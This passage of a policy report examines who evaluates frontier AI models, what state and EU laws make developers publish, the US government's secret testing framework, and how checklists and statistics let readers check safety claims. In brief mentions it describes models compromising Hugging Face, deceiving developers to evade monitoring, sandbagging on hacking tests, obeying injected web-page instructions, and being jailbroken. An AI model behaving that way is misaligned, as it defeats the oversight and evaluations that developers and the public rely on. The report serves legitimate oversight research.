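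The researchers draw a more cautious conclusion than the headline figure suggests. They find "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify, and the data support that. To learn whether the models became safer, somebody would have to repeat the original tests on later versions or check a sample of the 154 cases against the companies' internal records. Casper has a known position in this debate. He co-wrote both papers on evaluators' access and signed the open letter, and the works agree partly because some of the same people wrote them.

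### Money, selection and evidence

Evaluators who can publish freely may still soften their conclusions if they need the developer's next contract. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic chose and pays the firm, and said this was not how the arrangement should work, according to coverage linked by Stan. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. It would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, a condition that may be hard for an arm of a large consultancy to meet.

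*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked several evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Such ties give people who dislike a finding an easy reason to reject it when they cannot check the data, even though the ties do not make the finding wrong.

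Evaluators also have a stake in what they find. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming findings about new models appeal to the media and company founders, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests of capability. He proposes that evaluation firms sell technical services as ordinary businesses, while governments and civil society decide which tests to order. This would separate the people who run the tests from those who argue for more testing, though a business that depends on these orders would still want to please its customers.

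The companies' promises of September 2026 mostly concerned access, and commentators soon objected that access alone does not produce usable results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes this objection. The investigation at OpenAI after its models had compromised Hugging Face illustrates the problem. METR and the research group Redwood Research worked on site for six days instead of the planned two because OpenAI agreed to further visits. But they could not run the most obvious test, which was to question the model involved, or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

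The science of evaluation is also unsettled, as Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Without an agreed way to interpret the results, even an evaluator with full access can produce a report that each side reads as it likes. The safety frameworks of five large developers also sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

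### A clearinghouse to choose the evaluators

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, fund the field through fees from developers that opt in, and assign an accredited evaluator to each audit. Because developers would no longer choose their evaluators, an evaluator that reported unfavorable findings would have less reason to fear losing its next job. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare the present system to one in which car buyers rely on manufacturers' own word about crash safety.

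Many academics test public models without asking anyone for permission, so the statement that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select is too strong. But it is close to accurate for tests before release or inside a company, where the developer controls access.

The weakest part of the plan is that developers can opt out. Those with the most to hide have the least reason to join, unless governments or large customers insist on an audit. Few organisations can do this work, so neutral assignment could send a less expert team than the developer would have chosen. Accreditation could also fix poor methods in place while the field is still learning. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies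 more than the public.

Political control is another danger. Garcia and Siegel Singh accept that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why they want private evaluators to do the technical work. But whoever runs the clearinghouse would accredit those evaluators and assign their audits. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration with similar influence over the clearinghouse could favour friendly evaluators or spare a friendly company.

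An industry body would be further from the White House but closer to the companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself. Evaluators who worry about depending on developers would then be subject to the influence of several companies instead of one.

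Either kind of body would still have to decide what the public sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Readers would know that the developer had not picked the evaluator, but they would have to trust the result without seeing the full report.

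### Reporting flaws without an invitation

A clearinghouse would do little for a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model without having been hired to look. In software security, such researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, give the company a set period to fix it, and then publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a version for AI, with a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected developer. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

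The proposal also includes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Without one, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may break the terms of service and risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. Fear of liability can also lead evaluators working under contract to test less or tone down what they report, so Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour into their agreements.

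Coordinated reporting could also fill much of the gap in the Belfer Center data. If the shared centre kept a public register with the date of each report and the company's reply, companies could disclose fixes they now keep private without explaining how the attacks worked. An empty entry would then be stronger evidence than it is today that a flaw had not been fixed.

Companies object that attackers could pose as researchers. Charnock and colleagues propose protecting contracted evaluators only while they keep to an agreed scope and methods. Uninvited researchers have no such agreement, so the developer would have to publish rules in advance, such as requiring them to leave other people's data alone and to report a flaw before publicising it. Telling researchers from attackers is difficult because both can use the same prompts to test whether a model will help make a weapon.

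Disclosure deadlines are harder to set for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code in days, but a model's tendency to give dangerous help may have no single cause, and the developer may need to retrain the model. If the developer has already released the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies. Publishing the full method after 90 days would then help attackers and could not prompt a repair, so it may be better for the researcher to publish that the flaw exists and how severe it is, but keep the method private.

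## What do governments require to be published, and what do they keep secret?

Legislators have begun to set a minimum for what AI developers must publish about their tests. California's law is in force, New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The US federal government, by contrast, stopped publishing its own tests of AI models in 2026, after previously releasing some of them, and has since finished a testing framework that it refuses to release.

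### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of the three state measures to become law, and the other two share much of its wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier text with one close to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July.

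All three apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish test results.

| Law | What the public gets | What only an authority gets | What the developer may cut from public documents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; by release day, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets, and details that bear on its cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | January 2026 |
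| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same summaries, on a schedule the state accepts; incident reports within 72 hours | The same | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same summaries, in machine-readable form; from 2028, the framework and a redacted report of a yearly audit | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | The same, including in the audit report | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
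| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full model reports with evaluation results; reports of serious incidents | Commercially sensitive material, and details that would weaken safeguards | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must test such models and record the results in technical documentation for the authorities, but the Act does not require them to publish the results.

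The EU's provisions for publication are in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply that dates from July 2025. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a full report on each model, including random samples of the prompts and answers from their tests. European officials can therefore see a little of the item-level evidence, which the American states do not ask for. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as" one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which leaves them a lot of discretion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined.

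### How much the laws will reveal

The state laws require summaries of results, but the provisions on these reports do not specify how detailed a summary must be. They do not mention the number of tasks, the elicitation, the human baseline or the results of individual tasks, so a line such as "solved 60% of cyber tasks" might well be enough. Developers can also comply by including the required summaries in a system card, and the largest developers' cards already go far beyond these requirements.

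The laws should therefore matter most when a developer would otherwise publish late, as Google did with its "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or not at all. Calling a release a "preview" would make no difference under SB 53, which counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Google released a model above the computing threshold in the same way today, it would have to publish a report that day.

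The state laws also take away some of developers' freedom to decide which models count, a freedom OpenAI used to exempt GPT-4.1. The laws instead go by the amount of computation used in training, which is harder to dispute but a poor measure of ability. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and none of the three laws would require a report on it. The California Legislature partly foresaw this, noting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further laws.

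The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty again. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step seems to fall outside this part of the definition, even if the model does most of the work. Many hacking tests measure this kind of help, so a developer could argue that the results don't belong in the required summary.

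The public learns little about models that companies use only internally. Internal use does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a public report. Developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but all three states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may therefore know something about the unreleased models that companies use for their own research, but a journalist can't get that information through a records request. New York will publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about critical incidents from 2028, and Illinois will do so from 2029.

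An alarming test finding also doesn't always count as an incident. Under the laws, it is a critical incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to bring it out. This exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests, but it leaves the public dependent on the system card to learn about them.

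The laws give readers two safeguards that voluntary reports lack. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. When it cuts something from a published document, it must describe and justify the cut as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. Leaving out an entire bad result might also count as misleading, but a court would have to decide.

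Fines are a weak incentive by comparison. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted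 copy.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether the model is dangerous. A company with weak tests could pass if it ran them as its framework describes. But the auditor could catch a published summary that doesn't match the internal results, which no reader of a system card can do. State officials receive the redacted report too, so the auditor may know more than the government that required the audit.

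### How CAISI stopped publishing

The federal government's main civilian tester is CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The publications showed that a government could release results on American companies' models with the companies' cooperation.

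CAISI's later reports drew more attention for their findings on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These models are now old, and companies can no longer get a comparison of current Chinese and American models from CAISI.

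On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's article "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the same article the next day, so it and the Gizmodo piece are not independent evidence that officials gave the instruction.

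Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials, the national cyber director and the head of science policy, and called for CAISI to resume publishing. The *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), published on June 30, praises the unit as a trusted resource for American companies and for its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. The administration shares the purpose of those comparisons, so the halt is harder to explain as a dispute between supporters and opponents of regulation.

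The pause had not ended by November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute was filling in. CAISI also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

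The account of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House comes from two former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think CAISI could gain influence, and perhaps funding, by moving closer to the president. Both could happen, and while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if a political office changes CAISI's conclusions.

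### The classified benchmark and the unreleased framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order behind the pause, on June 2. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to build two things.

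The order's provisions included a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies were to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models qualify. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require it to publish anything.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

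The order does not name CAISI, and the lead agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The classified process covers only hacking, but CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing reports on any of its model reviews. A CAISI report on a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, would reveal nothing about the NSA's hacking benchmark. The order alone therefore does not explain why all of CAISI's reports had to stop.

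The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives August 1 as the deadline for defining a covered frontier model. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

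Pressure to publish the White House framework for testing AI models grew in September. On September 3, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Days later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking for the framework. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

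The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything in them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two named White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The government then agreed with Protect Democracy to release more records, but in early November it declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices Senator Budd had written to in June.

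Marcus describes the framework as a secret system for deciding which frontier models companies can release. That goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary. But nobody outside the government and a few companies can check how voluntary participation is in practice, because the White House is withholding the document they would need.

### Why the tasks should stay secret

The order does not explain why the hacking benchmark has to be classified, but there is a good case for it. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it knows of flaws and methods that few others do. A realistic test might ask a model to find one of those flaws, and publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. Publication would also risk contamination.

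Critics of the framework mostly do not dispute this argument. The organisations that wrote in September asked for the framework, not the tasks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu also accepts that the benchmark will remain classified, but she objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes.

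Kirgis and colleagues could find the faults in τ-Bench Airline only because they had the tasks and transcripts. A similar fault in the NSA's benchmark could make a dangerous model look weak or lead to restrictions on an ordinary one. The NSA has many skilled people, but they could still make such mistakes, as skilled designers of public tests have.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan would add time and cost, and it would protect the assessors from company influence better than from government influence, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. Still, a second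 group of experts with access to the tasks would find some errors without any task having to become public.

### Who gains from secret criteria

The argument for hiding the criteria depends on which criteria the government means. A developer that knew the exact score at which the NSA designates a model could try to keep its next model just below it. The developer might train the model to do badly on hacking problems that look like tests, but anyone who retrained the model could recover much of the ability.

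Keeping the tasks secret already guards against much of this, just as students can know an exam's pass mark without knowing its questions. A foreign government would also gain little from knowing the threshold for a test it can't see. Since the order allows the government to share assessments with developers, the companies best placed to game the threshold may be able to work out roughly where it lies, in which case secrecy would mainly keep the number from everyone else.

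By contrast, the state law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company may therefore have to explain its threshold for dangerous hacking ability publicly while the government classifies the threshold it uses for the same model. The two duties do not conflict, because state law lets developers redact what national security requires. But readers will see only the company's threshold, so they cannot compare it with the government's.

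Much of the framework probably covers matters that would help an attacker even less, such as how a company submits a model, how the government protects the company's secrets, and what happens if the two sides disagree. The White House did not classify the document. Officials may have other reasons to withhold parts of it, such as a company's confidential comments on a draft, but they could remove those comments and publish the rest. Liu argues that NIST should at least publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because no organisation can currently tell whether it qualifies.

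Companies that have seen the rules gain an advantage from this secrecy. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that know the rules can plan their releases around a 30-day review, while others may learn of a problem only after they have spent money on a launch. Developers that release their models' weights have the most to lose from a late objection, because they can't withdraw the weights once they are public.

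This advantage may be modest today, since few small companies build models that could plausibly cross a threshold for advanced hacking. But the threshold is classified, so a small company can't tell whether its models are safely below it. It can ask the government only by joining a scheme whose terms it hasn't read.

Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The redacted pages show neither corruption nor abuse, but her worry is reasonable, because an administration that applies unpublished rules to a few companies could favour one of them without leaving evidence that the others could use to object.

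### When results should come out

The case for secrecy is much stronger for results on an unreleased model than for results on one the public can already use. If the government reported that a model still under development could break into well-defended networks, foreign spies would know which company's weights to steal. Companies that make widely used software would also need time to fix the flaws the model had found. Delaying publication until the model is released would meet both concerns.

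After a model is released, an adversary can test it and read the developer's system card. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, so a short government statement agreeing or disagreeing would give attackers little new information. Everyone else would learn whether a tester that doesn't sell the model had reached the same conclusion. Detailed results are more sensitive, because attackers could use a list of the exact systems a model can defeat to pick easy targets.

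Reports on Chinese models carry a different risk. The developer might use a published weakness to improve its product, and criminals might exploit the weakness before it is fixed. China's government has little need for CAISI's reports to learn what DeepSeek can do. But American companies and public bodies use these models and need to know whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page. CAISI could publish how often the attacks worked without publishing the attacks.

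When the government acts on a finding, the public has an even stronger claim to see some of the evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model after a White House security directive. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Ramkumar said that officials feared users could word their prompts to get past safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. Outsiders could not tell how many attempts the bypass took or whether rival models had the same weakness. Either fact could change a reader's view of the decision, and the government could disclose both without revealing the prompts.

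Secrecy also affects the people who defend against AI-assisted attacks, though the order helps them more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and it directs officials to make security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital can install a fix without knowing which model found the flaw, but better public information about what models can do would help it decide how much to spend on security and which attacks to prepare for.

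Other governments may not see the assessments either. The order mentions sharing them with developers and researchers but not with allies, though allies may receive something through intelligence channels. They can still read the combined results that UK AISI publishes, which don't identify individual models. The Associated Press points out that American officials share car crash-test data with the public, but that comparison doesn't justify publishing everything about AI models, because an enemy could use some of that information to plan an attack, which isn't true of crash data.

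## How much can a reader check in a published evaluation?

A developer can probably satisfy the American state laws with a short summary of its test results, which leaves readers to trust its conclusion. STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, describes what readers would need to judge that conclusion themselves. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, were written for question sets about chemistry and biology. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one on which it gives only the minimum.

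STREAM grades how well a test is reported. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks as long as readers can see what is wrong with the test. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper.

### What STREAM asks for, and why

A report should begin with the threat: who might cause the harm, with what kind of weapon, and which ability of the model would help them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the test matches the threat, or notice a threat that nobody tested. It should also give the scores that would show the model has or lacks the ability, and state whether the developer chose those scores before seeing the results.

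In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set a threshold of 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, the score of novices with a science degree. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert advice. One that scores higher might, but answering such questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory, so the developer would have to test further. Developers should also publish one sample question with an answer, redacted if necessary, and state whether it is typical, because an example often shows how hard a test is better than a description does.

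Nine criteria cover how the test works. Developers should give the number of questions and, if they used only part of a test, explain how they chose that part, since a harder selection lowers the score. They should describe the answer format and scoring, because multiple-choice options can contain clues. They should also name who wrote and checked the answer key, because even well-known tests contain errors. If people grade the answers, developers should report the graders' qualifications, how they worked and how often they disagreed. If an AI model grades them, developers should report which model it was, its instructions and whether its grades matched those of experts. Some models give higher marks to answers from models in their own family.

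A model can score poorly because it is weak, because it refused, or because the testers did little to elicit its abilities. To help readers tell which, the report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, any attempts to get around them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.

STREAM recommends reporting the average score and often the best score, since one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. It also recommends reporting a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, such as with more tools.

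Readers then need something to compare the score with. If the developer tested people, it should report how many, what they were experts in, how it recruited them, how they scored, and what time, tools and pay they had. Experts who are rushed or bored score lower, which makes the model look better than it is. A developer that tested no people should explain why and offer another comparison. An earlier model is an easy one to use, but small improvements can add up to a dangerous model even when each looks minor compared with the last.

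The last five criteria connect the results to the decision. The developer should explain which evidence mattered most and what results would have changed its conclusion, ideally having filed those conditions with an outsider beforehand so that it can't change them later. It should predict how much the model might improve over the next few months, because users often find better ways to use a model after release and others need time to prepare. It should also say how long its safety staff had to consider the results, since a few hours would suggest haste, and whether they disagreed about them.

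McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it meets all 28 criteria. This is a very demanding standard, and no large developer came close to meeting it in 2025.

### How three system cards scored in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, published between April and June that year. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered the companies' objections.

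Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The best reporting the auditors found in any of the cards fully met 8 of the 23 and partly met another 8, while no card met the other 7. Individual tests scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

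Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the same virology test. Only Google's card gave margins of error, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards gave the scores of human experts.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, but readers can still learn much more about the danger from it than from a comparison with earlier models.

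The o3 card shows how a test's answer format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. After the card was published, SecureBio, which developed the test, recommended asking for all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

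None of the three cards included a sample question, the full elicitation conditions, or a concrete account of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts anyone can look up or for the kind of planning an attacker would need help with. One redacted question would reveal very little, though developers may have worried about security or contamination. Elicitation details can be more sensitive, but an outside body could vouch for them, as STREAM proposes.

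Reed and colleagues chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published either no report on their main models or too little to grade, so the audit probably makes the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was.

### What had changed by autumn 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 does better on some of these criteria. In it, Anthropic connects its conclusion to a defined threshold and judges "with some uncertainty" that the model can't replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon.

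The card also gives some of the elicitation details that the 2025 cards lacked. In a task on designing RNA sequences, the model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours.

Outsiders soon used these numbers to compare the model's resources with those of the people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that a million tokens cost $50, while researchers in this field earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It suggests that the model would probably have scored higher with a larger budget. The budget matters because the threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which could easily spend more than $50 on an attempt. Anthropic could address this by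 publishing the score at several budgets, the kind of alternative condition recommended in STREAM.

The review also finds that Anthropic relied heavily on the judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final model for several other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of this one. The reviewers still agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold.

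At least one weakness from 2025 remains. The number that Mowshowitz found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card is the kind of information that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three cards they examined.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Readers need results both with and without safeguards, because attackers can get around the safeguards by using cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), retraining the model through a service meant for customers, or stealing its weights.

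Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what follows from each combination of results:

| | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards on | Often complies despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the dangerous ability | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
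| Has the dangerous ability | May be safe to offer online with restrictions; the developer must protect the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A reader who sees only one of the two tests knows the row or the column but not the cell.

In their March 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and published no results with safeguards on. Google reported only tests with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards by retraining the model with few restrictions. It wrote that the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no rates. Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, without specifying which version it had tested. Alibaba published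 a cursory test of refusals, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model.

The researchers also ran a small test. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o turn these questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe. Both o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky.

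Bowen and colleagues argue that testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests is useful for planning, even if a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't help or that it won't. If a harmless model complies with such requests, the developer learns that its safeguards are weak before it has a model that needs them.

Many developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so to test it without safeguards they have to make a separate unrestricted version, which someone could steal. The extra training can also make the model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two tests in the o1 system card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. The unrestricted score may therefore not be the model's maximum.

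### What a small test can show

Many tests of dangerous abilities are small, because specialists have to write and grade each task. A model that solves 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%, might have solved 9 or 15 of another 20 tasks of the same kind. A margin of error shows how much the score could vary with the choice of tasks.

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true success rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the score. For 12 out of 20, these are the values of *p* within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20) of 0.6, which range from about 39% to 78%. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 70%, which is inside this range, it couldn't show from this test alone that the model was below the threshold.

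A model that scores zero in a small number of attempts may still have a substantial success rate. If its true success rate is *p*, it fails 20 independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^20, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. So after 20 failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%. At a 14% rate, an attacker with ten tries would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need about 300 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1%.

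Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than trying new ones. The invented developer recorded 240 successes in 400 attempts at hacking tasks. If those attempts were independent, the interval would be 55% to 65%. But the steady model solves the same 24 of the 40 tasks every time, so the repeats add nothing, and the interval based on 24 successes in 40 is 45% to 74%. Readers need both the number of tasks and the number of runs to judge which interval is closer to the truth.

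Small samples can still reveal large differences. In the test by Bowen and colleagues, complying with half of the 39 requests gives a confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%, while complying with 5 of 39 gives one of about 6% to 27%. GPT-4o was therefore clearly more compliant than the other three models, but 39 requests are too few to rank those three.

### How selective reporting changes a score

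These calculations assume that the developer reports everything it ran. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it has a 25% chance of solving at least 12 of 20 in a single setup. If the developer tries five such setups and reports only the best result, the chance that the published score is 60% or more rises to 77%.

When testing for dangerous abilities, developers should look for the setup that produces the highest score, because attackers will look for it too. But a company that wants to seem safe has a reason to report the lowest score. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical model scores 47% in the standard setup, 53% with better supporting software, and 64% when it also has more computing time and five tries at each question. If the danger threshold were 60%, only the last result would exceed it. Readers need all three results and need to know whether an attacker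 could afford the third setup.

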